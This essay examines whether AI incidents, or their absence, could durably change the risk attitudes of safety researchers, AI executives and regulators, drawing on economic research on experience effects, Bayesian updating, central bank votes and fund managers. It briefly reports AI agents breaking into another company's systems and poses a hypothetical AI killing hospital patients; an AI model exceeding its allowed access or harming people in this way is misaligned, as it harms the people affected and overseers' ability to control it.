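# How AI incidents, or their absence, may lastingly shape the risk attitudes of researchers and regulators

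## What it would mean for an AI incident to form someone's attitude to risk

People who live through a crisis often take different risks for years afterwards. This is an experience effect, a change in someone's attitude to risk caused by living through an event, beyond what knowing the facts about it would cause. In the best-known example, *Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2009) found that stock-market returns early in life still influenced how Americans invested several decades later.

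A serious failure of an AI system, or many years without one, may similarly change how much risk a smaller set of people accept for the rest of their careers. The three most important groups are safety researchers, who study how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it; heads of AI companies, who decide what to build, when to release it and when to stop; and policymakers and their officials, who write and enforce the rules.

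Researchers, executives and legislators rarely experience an incident in the same way. A researcher may spend weeks in the logs of a system that misbehaved, while a chief executive deals with lawyers and angry customers, and a legislator reads a two-page briefing. If living through an event matters more than knowing about it, one incident could change the researcher's attitude to risk for life but barely affect the legislator's.

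The change could also leave someone too cautious or not cautious enough. Overreaction means taking precautions whose burden outweighs the harm they could reasonably be expected to prevent. Complacency means taking less precaution than the evidence warrants because one has never experienced serious harm. Judging that someone has overreacted or become complacent requires some idea of how far a sensible person would have changed their mind.

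### Preference, belief and rule

A person's risk attitude is how much danger they accept in a decision, and it has two parts. Risk preference is their willingness to accept a gamble whose odds everyone knows and agrees on. Belief about risk is the probability and severity they assign to a harm. An incident can change either one. It can also change the rules an organisation follows, which are separate from any individual's attitude.

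Suppose an AI company has a bad incident in the spring, and its chief executive holds back a new model in the autumn. Perhaps the executive thinks the odds of disaster have not changed but is now less willing to accept them. Perhaps the incident persuaded the executive that disaster is likelier than the company had assumed. Or perhaps the executive's views have not changed at all, and the board adopted a policy over the summer that requires two more months of testing. In each case, an outsider sees only that the model is late.

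The difference affects how long the caution lasts. New evidence can reverse a belief, but there is no obvious reason for it to change a preference, since the person never disputed the odds. A rule stays in force until someone repeals it, and it binds even people who know nothing about the event behind it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that activists used to push for controls on other technologies, traces the review boards for American research on human subjects partly to two scandals of the early 1970s, the Willowbrook hepatitis study and the Tuskegee syphilis study. Board members can turn down a proposal today without having any feelings about Tuskegee.

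A legislator's vote is weak evidence of their attitude to risk. They may vote for an AI safety bill because of fear, a revised estimate of the risk, a party bargain or the polls. Survey answers are not much clearer. Someone who is "very concerned" about AI may think harm is likely, may think it is unlikely but terrible, or may just dislike taking risks. Household surveys have the same problem. The published version of *Depression Babies* found that people who had lived through poor stock returns reported less willingness to take financial risk and were also more pessimistic about future returns.

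In *What makes depression babies different*, Lejarraga, Woike and Hertwig (2024) used an experiment to try to separate changes in preference from changes in belief. Some participants invested through a simulated market crisis, while others learned about it from graphs. The researchers measured how much risk each group took and their risk preferences. They also rewarded accurate predictions of the market's future value, to encourage participants to reveal what they expected. Overall, those who had lived through the crisis took less risk. The researchers detected no change in their expectations or preferences, though this doesn't prove that none occurred. In statistical models, risk taking was associated with preferences but not with expectations, which hints that preferences matter more, but the experiment found no clear causal link. If a laboratory study designed to separate preference from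 belief struggles to do so, a roll-call vote is very unlikely to succeed.

A study of AI decision-makers would do better to measure three things separately: the probability a person assigns to a specified harm occurring by a specified date, their choices between gambles with stated odds, and their organisation's written rules before and after the incident.

### Formative incidents, warning shots, near misses and false alarms

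A formative incident is an event that changes people's attitudes to risk for years after they live through it. The Great Depression is the usual example. Nobody can identify a formative incident on the day it happens, because the definition depends on what people do long afterwards.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could raise concern about worse ones. OpenAI used the phrase for its own agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). But the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people worry about later ones, and uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern about an existential risk. No AI incident so far would meet that narrower definition of a warning shot.

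A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm and by chance did not, such as the Cold War occasions on which a commander almost ordered a nuclear attack. A false alarm is a public warning of harm that does not then occur. In 1976, for example, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. False alarms are hard to count because a warning can look false afterwards when people prevented the harm by heeding it.

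Whether an event works as a warning depends a good deal on who is looking. Gwern Branwen, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, argues that calling an event a warning shot expresses a conclusion rather than an observation. By definition, nothing terrible happened, so one person may see a disaster narrowly avoided where another sees a minor, easily patched bug. Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, argues that an event will jolt people only if they already understand the danger. In Elmore's hypothetical example, an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals blame a power cut or a bad software update, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause.

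That scenario is invented, but in some real cases the size of the reaction had little to do with the size of the harm. Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, widely noticed harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a clear example, since the United States passed its Oil Pollution Act the next year. The cloning of Dolly the sheep hurt nobody and had little to do with genetically modified crops, yet a catalogue by AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's turn against those crops in the late 1990s. Covid-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but the same catalogue records no significant change in policy on virus research. Some of the catalogue's entries are less certain than others, so these cases are only illustrations.

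### How far one event should move an estimate

The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which combines what a person believed beforehand with how well the new evidence fits each possibility. For accidents counted by the year the arithmetic is short. Call the unknown probability of an accident in any one year p, and describe a person's uncertainty about p by a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two settings, α and β. The settings behave like an imaginary past record of α accidents and β quiet years. The person then watches t real years and counts S accidents. The updated estimate, in the form that Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, uses to study American flood insurance, is:

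(S + α) / (t + α + β)

Someone who puts the yearly risk of a serious accident at 1% but holds the view weakly might have a Beta(1, 99) belief, as if they had seen one accident in a hundred years. An accident in the next year would raise their estimate to 2/101, or about 2.0%, while ten quiet years would instead lower it to 1/110, or about 0.9%. A colleague might also say 1% but hold the view firmly, as Beta(10, 990). A survey that asked both for their estimates beforehand would record no difference between them. But the same accident would raise the colleague's estimate only to 11/1001, or about 1.1%, and the same ten quiet years would lower it only to 10/1010, or 0.99%.

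| Starting belief (1% a year in every case) | After one accident in one year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly held, Beta(10, 990) | 1.1% | 0.99% |
| Weakly held, Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Little more than a guess, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 10% | 0.5% |

So a large change of mind can be correct when someone has little evidence. A researcher whose estimate rises tenfold after a single AI accident may be panicking, or may have known that the earlier estimate rested on almost no evidence. Similarly, someone who was guessing may reasonably halve their estimate after ten uneventful years, but an engineer with the equivalent of a thousand years of data would be complacent to do so. Nobody has a century of records on autonomous AI agents, so most honest estimates belong nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

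A period without incidents never brings the estimated risk to zero. The National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022) recounts how, when commercial flights were new, someone proposed insurance against mid-air collisions. Although no such collision had happened, a simple Bayesian model put the probability at around 14%.

The formula also bears on how long a reaction should last. In all three rows, the estimate takes 99 more quiet years to return to 1%, because 1% means one accident in a century. A rational reaction therefore fades slowly, so a lasting change of belief is not in itself a sign of bias. A jump that fades quickly is better evidence of poor learning than a jump alone. Gallagher found that flood insurance take-up among American homeowners rose by as much as 9% after a flood, but within about nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable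 from zero. Homeowners who used the whole flood record would have shown a smaller jump and a slower decline. The pattern fitted better if they gave older years less weight. If the weight shrinks by a tenth each year, for instance, the whole record never counts for more than ten years of evidence, so each new flood changes the estimate sharply.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, includes a learner of this kind. After each period, the learner keeps most of the old estimate and gives a fixed weight to the latest outcome, whether or not it was a crisis. If that weight is a tenth and the starting estimate is 1%, one crisis would raise the estimate to 10.9%, and ten quiet periods would instead lower it to 0.35%. The same bad habit can therefore make one person both overreact and grow complacent. These figures are close to the guesser's in the table. But new outcomes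 move the guesser's estimate less as the record grows, while this learner would react just as strongly after a century of data.

The beta benchmark itself has several weaknesses. It assumes that p stays the same, but AI systems change every year. In *Cognitive Debt*, risk builds up unseen during good times, so a fully informed Bayesian would not necessarily become calmer as those times continued. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, rejected simple Bayesian updating for reactors because it treats accidents as independent of one another. Their alternative, a weighted moving average, implied that the 2011 accident raised the next year's risk of a core meltdown somewhere in the world by a factor of ten, whereas the firm believer in the table would have raised their estimate by a tenth.

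It is also often unclear what counts as one trial, as *Virgin Versus Experienced Risks* (Kousky, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 2010) points out. For AI it could be a year, a model release or a single run of an agent. Near misses add to the ambiguity because they can be counted either way. If the person with the weak 1% belief counts a near miss as an accident, their estimate rises to 2.0%; if they count the year as quiet, it falls to 0.99%. Two people who start with the same belief and calculate correctly can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of two.

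*Inferences from alarming events* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1982) examines risks that people notice only when a large enough event occurs. People are tempted to assume that the first event they notice was only just large enough to get their attention, when smaller ones might have done so too. This mistake can easily lead them to overstate the risk threefold.

The benchmark is still useful, provided people state the strength of their belief before the event. Kousky and colleagues conjecture that people update too much after a kind of harm they had never considered, and too little after a familiar one. In their example, people should raise their estimate of a risk from 0.01% to 1% after it first occurs, but they raise it to 5%. A hundredfold increase would be correct, so their new estimate is five times too high. The availability heuristic, the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples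 come to mind, may contribute to both kinds of error. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) note in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* that it can push people toward action or inaction. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, deciding whether a precaution was worth taking requires a separate calculation.

### What would count as a lasting change

A poll three months after an incident can show that opinion changed. To show that the change lasted, researchers would have to follow the same people for decades or compare cohorts at the same age.

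Following the same people works only if the questions start before the event, because memory is unreliable. Kousky and colleagues cite a 2003 survey in which around 40% of law students believed they had rated the risk of terrorism higher before the attacks of September 2001 than they did at the time of the survey. AI researchers asked in 2036 how the events of 2026 affected them may be no more accurate. Following the same people is still necessary, because group figures can't separate changes in attitude from changes in membership. Gallagher had insurance figures only for whole communities, and could not tell how far residents had forgotten the flood and how far newcomers had replaced them. High staff turnover could likewise make a regulator less cautious even if no official changed their mind.

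A cohort is a group of people who were born, or who entered a profession, in the same years. Malmendier and Nagel use their results to explain why few young households held shares in the early 1980s, after a decade of disappointing returns, and why many did in the late 1990s, after a boom. Both cohorts were young, so youth cannot explain the difference. Comparing 30-year-olds with 60-year-olds in a single year would have mixed up the effects of experience and ageing. The two periods differed in much besides people's memories, so the study also controls for the calendar year. Malmendier and Nagel found that returns from early in life kept their influence, but recent returns had more. This only partly supports the common idea that events affect people most in the impressionable years, roughly 18 to 25, when attitudes may form most easily.

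The equivalent for AI would compare researchers and officials who started work before the incidents of 2026 with those who started after, each group ten years into the job. Nobody can complete that comparison before the late 2030s. Until then, the evidence on lasting change has to come mostly from people who lived through other events, and the longest records are about household finances.

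## Household surveys: how long a lived economic crisis affects risk taking

Only 13% of the Americans who lived through the Great Depression as teenagers or young adults went on to own shares, less than half the rate among later generations. In the research review *Experience Effects in Finance*, Malmendier (2021) finds it surprising that nobody documented this pattern in the twentieth century. The figure is consistent with the popular story that the crash frightened a generation away from the stock market for life, but a single crisis can't show that the crash was the cause, because that generation differed from later ones in many other ways.

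Malmendier and Nagel therefore studied the ups and downs of the American market over more than a century, rather than a single crash. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances and its predecessor, in which interviewers ask American households what they own and earn. The published study uses rounds from 1960 to 2007, each with a new sample of households. For each household, the researchers looked up the inflation-adjusted returns on shares and on long-term government bonds in every year since the household's head was born. They used a weighted average of those returns to represent the household's experience.

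This is a crude measure of people's experience because it depends only on their age and the year they were interviewed. It treats two 40-year-olds interviewed in the same year as having had the same experience, even if one had lost a fortune in shares and the other had never owned any.

The researchers compared experience with four kinds of risk taking: how much financial risk people said they would accept, whether they owned shares, whether they owned long-term bonds, and what proportion of their liquid assets they held in shares. In *Experience Effects*, a lecture on the research, Malmendier (2016) reports that 36.3% of American households put themselves in the lowest category, unwilling to take any financial risk. For a fifth outcome, expected returns, the researchers used a separate survey by UBS and Gallup that covered 1998 to 2007.

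The estimates compare households at the 10th percentile of experienced returns with those at the 90th. Malmendier reports that better experience of share returns raised the probability of owning shares by 10.2 percentage points, when the average ownership rate was 34.2%. In *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, a review of how recessions, wars and disasters change attitudes, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2024) report that the same difference in experience raised the probability of reporting a higher tolerance for risk by 10.3 points and the proportion of assets held in shares by 7.9 points. They also report that better experience of bond returns raised the probability of owning bonds by 11.4 points.

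Each extra percentage point of experienced return also went with an extra 0.5 to 0.6 points in the return that people expected from the market over the next year. That suggests experience works at least partly through beliefs about risk. Adam, Matveev and Nagel's *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?* tested and rejected the alternative explanation that nervous people shade their forecasts downwards, which would mean the answers really reflect risk preferences. People's forecasts were reliably much higher than the return on safe assets, which would make no sense if respondents had already subtracted something for risk, and they were not always pessimistic.

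Poor returns on shares or bonds put people off that asset but not the other. A general aversion to risk should have put them off both. If people who work on AI learn in the same way, an incident could have a lasting but narrow effect. For example, an executive whose company suffered a break-in by its own AI agents might become much stricter about network access but no stricter about biological misuse.

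Malmendier reports that the effect was about as strong among people with a college degree, and among those with above-average liquid assets, as among everyone else. A degree is a poor measure of expertise, but central bankers are experts, and their inflation forecasts also lean towards the inflation they have lived through.

### Separating age, period and cohort

Researchers comparing generations can't vary age, current year or year of birth while holding the other two fixed, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. Everyone who turned 60 in 1980, for example, was born in 1920. Yet each of the three may matter for its own reasons. Retired people have no salary to fall back on (an age effect), a boom affects everyone alive that year (a period effect), and people born in the same years may share a history that others lack (a cohort effect).

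Suppose share ownership rises by one percentage point with each year of age and depends on nothing else. The figures would look the same if ownership rose by one point each calendar year while each new birth cohort owned one point less than the cohort before it. No amount of survey data can show which description is right, so researchers have to rely on an assumption from outside the data.

Malmendier and Nagel assumed that birth cohort affects risk taking through the returns people have lived through. Those returns rise and fall with the market, so young people had experienced lower returns than older people in the early 1980s and higher returns in the late 1990s. Ageing alone would not produce this reversal, which let the researchers control for age and calendar year together, along with income, wealth and demographic differences. They could also add a separate control for almost every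 birth cohort, because a cohort's experience keeps changing as it grows older.

After a boom, the average household has more of its money in shares simply because shares are worth more. Without the controls for calendar year, that would look like a change in people's willingness to take risks.

The method can still go wrong if something else changed the gap between young and old at the same times as returns did. For example, if workplace pension plans had drawn young employees into shares during the 1990s, some of the plans' effect would look like an effect of experience. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because its thousands of households all lived through parts of the same history of one country's markets.

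### How quickly one event fades

*Depression Babies* doesn't assume that every year of a person's life counts equally. In its formula, the return from k years ago gets this weight:

w(k) = (age − k)^λ / [(age − 1)^λ + (age − 2)^λ + … + 1^λ]

The denominator adds up the same term for every year since birth, so that the weights sum to one. The exponent λ (lambda) controls how the weights change with time. If λ is 0, every year counts equally. If it is 1, the weights fall in a straight line from last year back to birth, and if it is above 1, they drop faster at first and then level off. A negative λ would make early childhood count most.

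The researchers estimated λ from the data at the same time as the size of the experience effect. Malmendier gives estimates of 1.3 for owning shares, 1.3 for owning bonds and 1.4 for stated risk tolerance, and uses 1.5 as the average across the study's estimates. With λ at 1.5, the formula gives a single year the following weights:

| Age in the year after the event | Weight that year | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
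|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 8.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

For the 30-year-old, the event's weight in the year after it happens is 29^1.5 divided by the sum of 1^1.5, 2^1.5 and so on up to 29^1.5, or about 156 divided by 1,890. Twenty years later the top of the fraction is still 156, but the bottom has grown to about 6,895 because the person has lived through more years, and the recent ones count for more.

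Younger people react more strongly to a crisis at first because they have fewer earlier experiences to weigh against it, but the difference between age groups almost disappears within twenty years.

A year's effect also depends on how unusual it was. American shares lost about 36% after inflation in 2008, compared with an average annual gain of 8.2% since 1871. In a summary of their study, Malmendier and Nagel estimated that the crash lowered a 30-year-old's experienced return by about 3 percentage points compared with an average year. They expected this to cut share ownership at that age by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 20%, if nothing else changed. For 60-year-olds, they expected half as large a fall. Most of the estimated effect is gone after thirty years. The summary puts the weight of 2008 at 6.7% for a 30-year-old in 2009, 3.8% for the same person in 2019 and 1.7% in 2039,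 while Malmendier's later lecture gives 8.9%, 4.0% and 2.0%.

Someone who weighted every year since 1871 equally would have given the crash only about 0.7% of the total weight. That is a reasonable benchmark if the odds have stayed the same throughout, and by that standard the 30-year-old in the table gives the latest year more than ten times too much weight, and the 50-year-old about seven times too much. But markets have changed since the nineteenth century, so people who put more weight on recent decades may be partly right.

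The formula applies to good years as well as bad ones. Ten calm years in a row make up about 64% of a 30-year-old's weighted experience and 43% of a 50-year-old's. If the formula also holds for AI, a decade without serious incidents would influence people at least as much as one bad year, and it would affect the youngest most.

### Restarting the clock at the start of a career

Because safety researchers have few AI incidents to remember from childhood, it may make more sense to count from the year they entered the profession, replacing age in the formula with years of work. This extrapolation is untested. Malmendier and Nagel fitted their formula to financial returns over whole lives, and a λ estimated from share ownership may be quite wrong for AI.

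With λ still at 1.5, the latest year carries about 58% of the total weight for someone four years into the job and about 12% for someone twenty years in. One bad year could outweigh everything else a junior researcher had seen at work. Ten years later, that year's weight would have fallen to about 1.9% for the junior researcher and 4.4% for the veteran. Newcomers would therefore react strongly at first, but the effect would largely fade. How much this matters for AI safety depends on the age and turnover of the field.

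The 58% figure for newcomers is sensitive to how experience is counted. It drops to 47% if their year of entry also counts as a year of experience. New employees also bring earlier experience, since many people read about AI disasters or use AI systems daily long before they work in the field. The extrapolation is most useful as a reason to record how long people have been in the field as well as how old they are.

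### The case for an impressionable age

The declining weights give no extra importance to experiences in youth. A 25-year-old reacts strongly to a crash only because they have few other years to weigh against it. The impressionable-years hypothesis from psychology instead holds that attitudes formed in early adulthood change little afterwards. Giuliano and Spilimbergo distinguish it from the hypothesis that people become steadily harder to change as they age, and from the hypothesis that they remain open to change throughout their lives.

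Krosnick and Alwin's 1989 study is the usual source for the claim that political views are most changeable between the ages of 18 and 25. They used two American election surveys that interviewed the same people three times over four years, one with 1,132 adults from 1956 to 1960 and the other with 1,320 adults from 1972 to 1976. They found that the youngest age group changed its political views most and that the next group changed far less. Giuliano and Spilimbergo point out that the design has serious limits. Each age group was small, nobody under 18 took part, and the analysis could not separate the effect of age from the effect of cohort. Four years is also too short to show whether attitudes formed at 22 last until 60.

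Memory follows a similar pattern. In 1985 Schuman and Scott asked 1,140 Americans to name the most important national or world events of the previous fifty years. The people who named the Second World War had most often been between 16 and 24 at the time, and those who named Vietnam had most often been between 15 and 27. But people can remember a war as important even if it didn't change their willingness to take risks.

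Giuliano and Spilimbergo's *Growing Up in a Recession* (2014) used regional differences to address the cohort problem. It drew on the General Social Survey, which records where Americans were living at age 16. Two people born in the same year in different regions share a national history, but only one may have grown up in a bad local recession. Comparing them removes whatever the whole cohort had in common, though it leaves other differences between the regions.

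The study became well known, but the *Review of Economic Studies* later retracted it because the original results could not be replicated. Giuliano and Spilimbergo have since redone the work with more years and more countries. In their review, they explain that they again find that recessions affect people most during the impressionable years, including part of adolescence. But people who went through a recession when young now appear to move to the political right and want less redistribution, whereas the retracted paper found that they moved to the left.

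Both versions find the same age pattern, but they disagree on the direction of the political change. The age pattern is therefore more secure than the direction, though a reversal of this kind should lower confidence in both. The same team produced both versions, so their agreement on age is not independent confirmation. The results also concern political views rather than risk attitudes.

#### Where the two accounts conflict

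Both accounts predict that young people will react most to a crisis, so a survey taken soon afterwards can't show which is right. The predictions differ in the long run. With declining weights, a crisis twenty years ago should have almost the same effect today on someone who was 25 at the time as on someone who was 50. If the impressionable-years hypothesis is right, the crisis should still affect the younger person's risk taking but not the older person's.

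Abramitzky and colleagues studied the financial crisis of 1989 to 1996 in Israel's kibbutzim, collective communities founded on socialist principles. They used election results from 1977 to 2019 to compare communities that the crisis hit hard with others that suffered less. Members of the worst-hit kibbutzim moved to the right politically. According to Giuliano and Spilimbergo, all age groups reacted similarly in the short term, but the change persisted only among the younger ones. The declining weights on past experience predict nearly the opposite, with the young reacting more strongly at first and their reaction later fading to the level of their elders.

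The household data favour the declining weights. Malmendier notes that *Depression Babies* also tried other shapes, including humps, steps and a U shape, and that none fitted better, though some would have let a particular stage of life count more. But the survey never followed the same households over time, and she accepts that longer records of the same people might distinguish the shapes more sharply. A special effect of youth could therefore exist but be too small to detect in these data.

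Both sides also argue from neuroscience, though neither argument adds much to the survey evidence. Giuliano and Spilimbergo mention that the adolescent brain differs from the adult one in its anatomy and chemistry, which could explain why experiences in youth have a special influence. Malmendier emphasises that the brain keeps reorganising itself throughout life, which could explain why later experiences can matter as much. She also concedes that it is daring to connect molecular changes with people's beliefs about the stock market.

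The studies may disagree partly because they measure different attitudes. An investor learns every year how the market has done, but a voter who decides at 20 that the government can't be trusted may never see that belief tested so clearly, and will probably mix with people who share it. Attitudes to AI could resemble either case. An engineer estimating how often agents break their restrictions gets new data every week, but a legislator may hold the same view of whether AI companies are honest despite a lot of contrary evidence.

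### Repeat tests of *Depression Babies*

Malmendier, Pouzo and Vanasco (2016), in *Investor Experiences and Financial Market Dynamics*, repeated the test with the Survey of Consumer Finances and found the same pattern. Cohorts that had experienced better share returns were more likely to own shares and put more of their liquid assets into them. Trading in shares also rose when the experiences of different cohorts diverged, as expected if people of different ages draw different conclusions from the same news. This confirmation is useful but not independent, because it relies on the same survey and shares an author with the original.

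Later data are more persuasive because nobody could have tuned the original analysis to fit them. The original study ended in 2007, before the financial crisis. When Malmendier extended one of its main graphs to 2019, the relationship between experience and share ownership became stronger. However, the graph shows only a simple correlation between the gap in experience between old and young people and the gap in their share ownership, without the full study's controls.

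Other researchers have found related effects using people's own returns, which are a better measure of personal experience than the national average. Kaustia and Knüpfer (2008) showed that investors who had earned good returns on newly listed shares later applied for more of them. Choi and colleagues (2009) found that employees whose retirement accounts had done well later saved more in them. These studies show that people repeat what has worked for them, but not that a bad year still affects their choices decades later.

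Research on inflation also supports the idea that experience shapes expectations. Malmendier's lecture describes a study with Nagel of 57 years of American consumer surveys, in which people's forecasts leaned towards the inflation they had lived through, again with more weight on recent years. D'Acunto and colleagues combined records from almost 100,000 households with surveys from 2015 and 2016, and found that people's expectations followed the prices they saw most often. Price rises affected those expectations, but price falls did not. The formula in *Depression Babies* has no such asymmetry. If people learn about AI in the same asymmetric way, incidents would raise their fear more than quiet years would lower it, and complacency would be a smaller danger than the stock-market evidence implies.

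### Whether "permanent" is the right word

Giuliano and Spilimbergo write in the 2024 version of their review that economic shocks permanently change several kinds of preference and belief. In the abstract of the journal version, *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs* (2025), they use the milder word "enduring" for the effects of experiences in young adulthood. In *Exposure, Experience, and Expertise*, Malmendier describes a long-lasting reaction that fades as people gather new experiences.

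The evidence suggests that a bad year's effect on financial risk taking keeps shrinking. For a 30-year-old, the year loses about half its weight in ten years and almost three-quarters in twenty. Under the declining weights, each year after birth keeps a little weight until death, so every effect is permanent in the sense that it never quite reaches zero. The same would be true under rational updating, so "permanent" describes something unusual only if it means that the effect stops shrinking at some point.

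Some effects may last longer than the formula implies. Malmendier asks whether people who leave the stock market after a crash stay pessimistic because they no longer experience its recovery as closely as investors do. Similarly, an AI company that cancels a product after an incident would never see the years of safe operation that might have changed its mind. The formula may also fit extreme events poorly. Giuliano and Spilimbergo question whether one smooth set of weights can describe such events, and an AI incident serious enough to alter careers would probably be extreme.

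No one in the Survey of Consumer Finances was interviewed both before a crash and again decades later, so the fading is inferred from people of different ages in different years. For financial risk, "long-lasting" is a better description than "permanent", because the effect can persist for decades but shrinks, and later events can outweigh it. The case for "permanent" is stronger in politics, where the kibbutz study found a change that persisted in people who had been young during the crisis but not in their elders.

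## Records of decisions by central bankers, investors, political leaders and doctors

Most people who answer household surveys are amateurs at investing. Most of the people who respond to AI incidents will be professionals with training, data and colleagues who can correct them. If expertise protects against experience effects, the household results mostly don't apply to these professionals.

Records of professional decisions offer a way to check whether past experiences shape attitudes to risk. They show what people did when deciding was their job, and often what colleagues with the same information did on the same day. But central bankers were not randomly assigned to grow up with inflation, nor leaders to see combat, so other differences between these people could explain their different choices.

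### Votes on American interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main American interest rate. Its voting members are governors, whom the president nominates, and some heads of regional Federal Reserve banks, whom the banks' own boards choose. Hawks on the committee favour higher rates to hold inflation down, while doves worry more about jobs and growth. Few officials are better informed, since staff prepare a new inflation forecast before each meeting.

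Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, studied the committee's votes from March 1951 to January 2014. They first worked out what inflation each member would have expected if the member had learned only from the years since their own birth. This imagined learner believes that inflation follows a simple pattern:

π(t+1) = α + φ₁π(t) + φ₄π(t−3) − φ₅π(t−4) + a random shock

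Here π(t) is inflation in quarter t, α helps to set its long-run level, φ₁ is how far one quarter's inflation carries over into the next, and the other two terms allow for the seasons. Every quarter the learner compares the forecast with what happened and adjusts the four numbers. The size of the adjustment depends on the gain:

gain = θ / (age in quarters)

The adjustment is divided by age, so a 45-year-old adjusts about 1.4 times as much as a 65-year-old after the same surprise. As in *Depression Babies*, recent years get the most weight and early childhood gets hardly any.

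The researchers set θ at 3.044, which Malmendier and Nagel had already estimated from a survey of ordinary consumers. Fitting θ to the votes would have made it easier to find a pattern by chance. The results barely changed with a value estimated from college graduates, and their direction stayed the same for any θ between 2 and 4.

Members usually support the chair's proposal, so the 7,350 votes include only 265 hawkish dissents and 160 dovish ones. The researchers compared members at the same meeting, who faced the same economy, and controlled for age, sex, role and the party of the president in office when each member joined. Within a meeting, members' experience-based forecasts typically differed by only 0.1 percentage points. A forecast 0.1 points higher raised the probability of a hawkish dissent by about 1.2 points, from an average of 4.0%, and lowered the probability of a dovish dissent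 by about 0.8 points, from an average of 2.4%, so each probability changed by roughly a third of its average.

Age alone did not determine which members were hawks. Around 1980, the youngest members had the highest experience-based forecasts because the inflation of the 1970s made up a larger share of their lives. From the mid-1980s, they adjusted faster to low inflation, and their forecasts fell below those of older members.

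Dissent is a crude measure of what members think. In November 1993 the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of the meetings after a delay, and the governors then dissented only six times in twenty years, though their opinions may not have changed. The researchers also counted phrases such as "high inflation" and "weak growth" in 4,298 speeches, and scored each speech from −1 for entirely dovish to +1 for entirely hawkish. An experience-based forecast 0.1 points higher was associated with a score about 0.03 higher, or a sixteenth of a standard deviation. The word count is noisy, but on this evidence experience explains little of how hawkish or dovish any one speech is.

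Committee members' inflation forecasts are the most useful record for distinguishing their beliefs from their preferences. In 383 forecasts from 1992 to 2004, members behaved as if they gave 37% of the weight to their own experience and 63% to the staff's forecast, which looks like a difference in beliefs. A member who simply hated inflation might also have exaggerated a forecast to make a point, but individual forecasts stayed secret for ten years, which would have made doing so less effective. Christina and David Romer had earlier found that departing from the staff forecast made the committee's forecasts less accurate, so members were probably not adding knowledge that the staff lacked.

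Experience may have affected the interest rate too. In 80 quarterly decisions from 1987 to 2007, the committee acted as if it gave roughly a quarter of the weight to its members' average experience-based forecast. By the paper's rough calculation, the rate would often have been half to one percentage point lower in the 2000s without this influence. This result is weaker than the others because it depends on a model of how the committee normally sets rates, the simplest version misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the calculation ignores how the economy would have responded to a lower rate. *The making of hawks and doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2021), the journal version, keeps the conclusions on votes, speeches, forecasts and the interest rate.

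### Whether presidents simply appointed hawks

When inflation is high, a worried president might appoint a known hawk. If that hawk were also younger than the other committee members, the president's choice would look like an effect of the hawk's experience of inflation. Malmendier and colleagues did not test this possibility directly, but several of their results count against it.

The effect remained after controlling for the appointing president's party and for time served on the committee. It was stronger among the heads of the regional banks, whom the president does not appoint. For them, a 0.1-point difference raised the probability of a hawkish dissent by about 2.6 points, from an average of 5.8%. The regional boards could also have chosen people for their views, but the speeches allow a stricter check. Comparing speeches by the same member at different times removes any fixed leaning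 that the member brought to the job. In this comparison, the estimated effect was slightly larger than before.

Appointments could still account for part of the pattern, since presidents may pick people already known as hawks. But if experience of the 1970s made those people hawks, it still affected policy, because presidents appointed them for their views. AI regulators could likewise become more cautious after an incident if ministers appoint people whom it alarmed.

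Expertise seems to have given these officials limited protection from the influence of their own experience. They knew the history and had the staff forecast, but still leaned towards the inflation they had lived through. The estimated weight on experience was lower in rate decisions than in personal forecasts, perhaps because deciding as a committee dampens the effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the weights differ.

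### Fund managers who had and had not seen a crash

Fund managers have more reason than central bankers to correct their mistakes, because they can lose clients and jobs, while central bankers seldom pay for a bad forecast out of their own pockets. Even so, Greenwood and Nagel (2009), in *Inexperienced investors and bubbles*, found that younger managers' funds held more technology shares than older managers' funds around the peak of the technology bubble, after allowing for each fund's usual style. Younger managers, unlike older ones, also bought shares whose prices had been rising. The study used age as a stand-in for experience, but younger managers may also differ from older ones in ambition or job security.

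*Who Neglects Risk?* (Chernenko, Hanson and Sunderam, 2015) examined how much American mutual funds invested during the mortgage boom in securities backed mostly by risky home loans. In 2003, experienced and inexperienced managers both held about 3% of their portfolios in these securities. By 2007, the inexperienced managers held 8.5% and the experienced ones 4.5%. The study classified each fund by its manager's experience at the end of 2004, so the gap could not come from funds later hiring young managers to join the boom.

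The events of a manager's career mattered more than its length. In 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed, which threw credit markets into turmoil. Managers who had worked through that year held noticeably less of the risky debt in 2007 than those who started soon afterwards. Among those who had worked through it, the third with the worst results in 1998 held less than the rest, and the difference was larger for managers who had been relatively new at the time. Everyone in the business presumably knew about 1998, so knowing about it was not enough to make managers as cautious as those who had worked through it.

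These results support counting experience from the start of a career rather than from birth, at least for people who learn about a danger mainly at work. Comparing managers by age instead of experience reduced the difference in holdings to about one percentage point.

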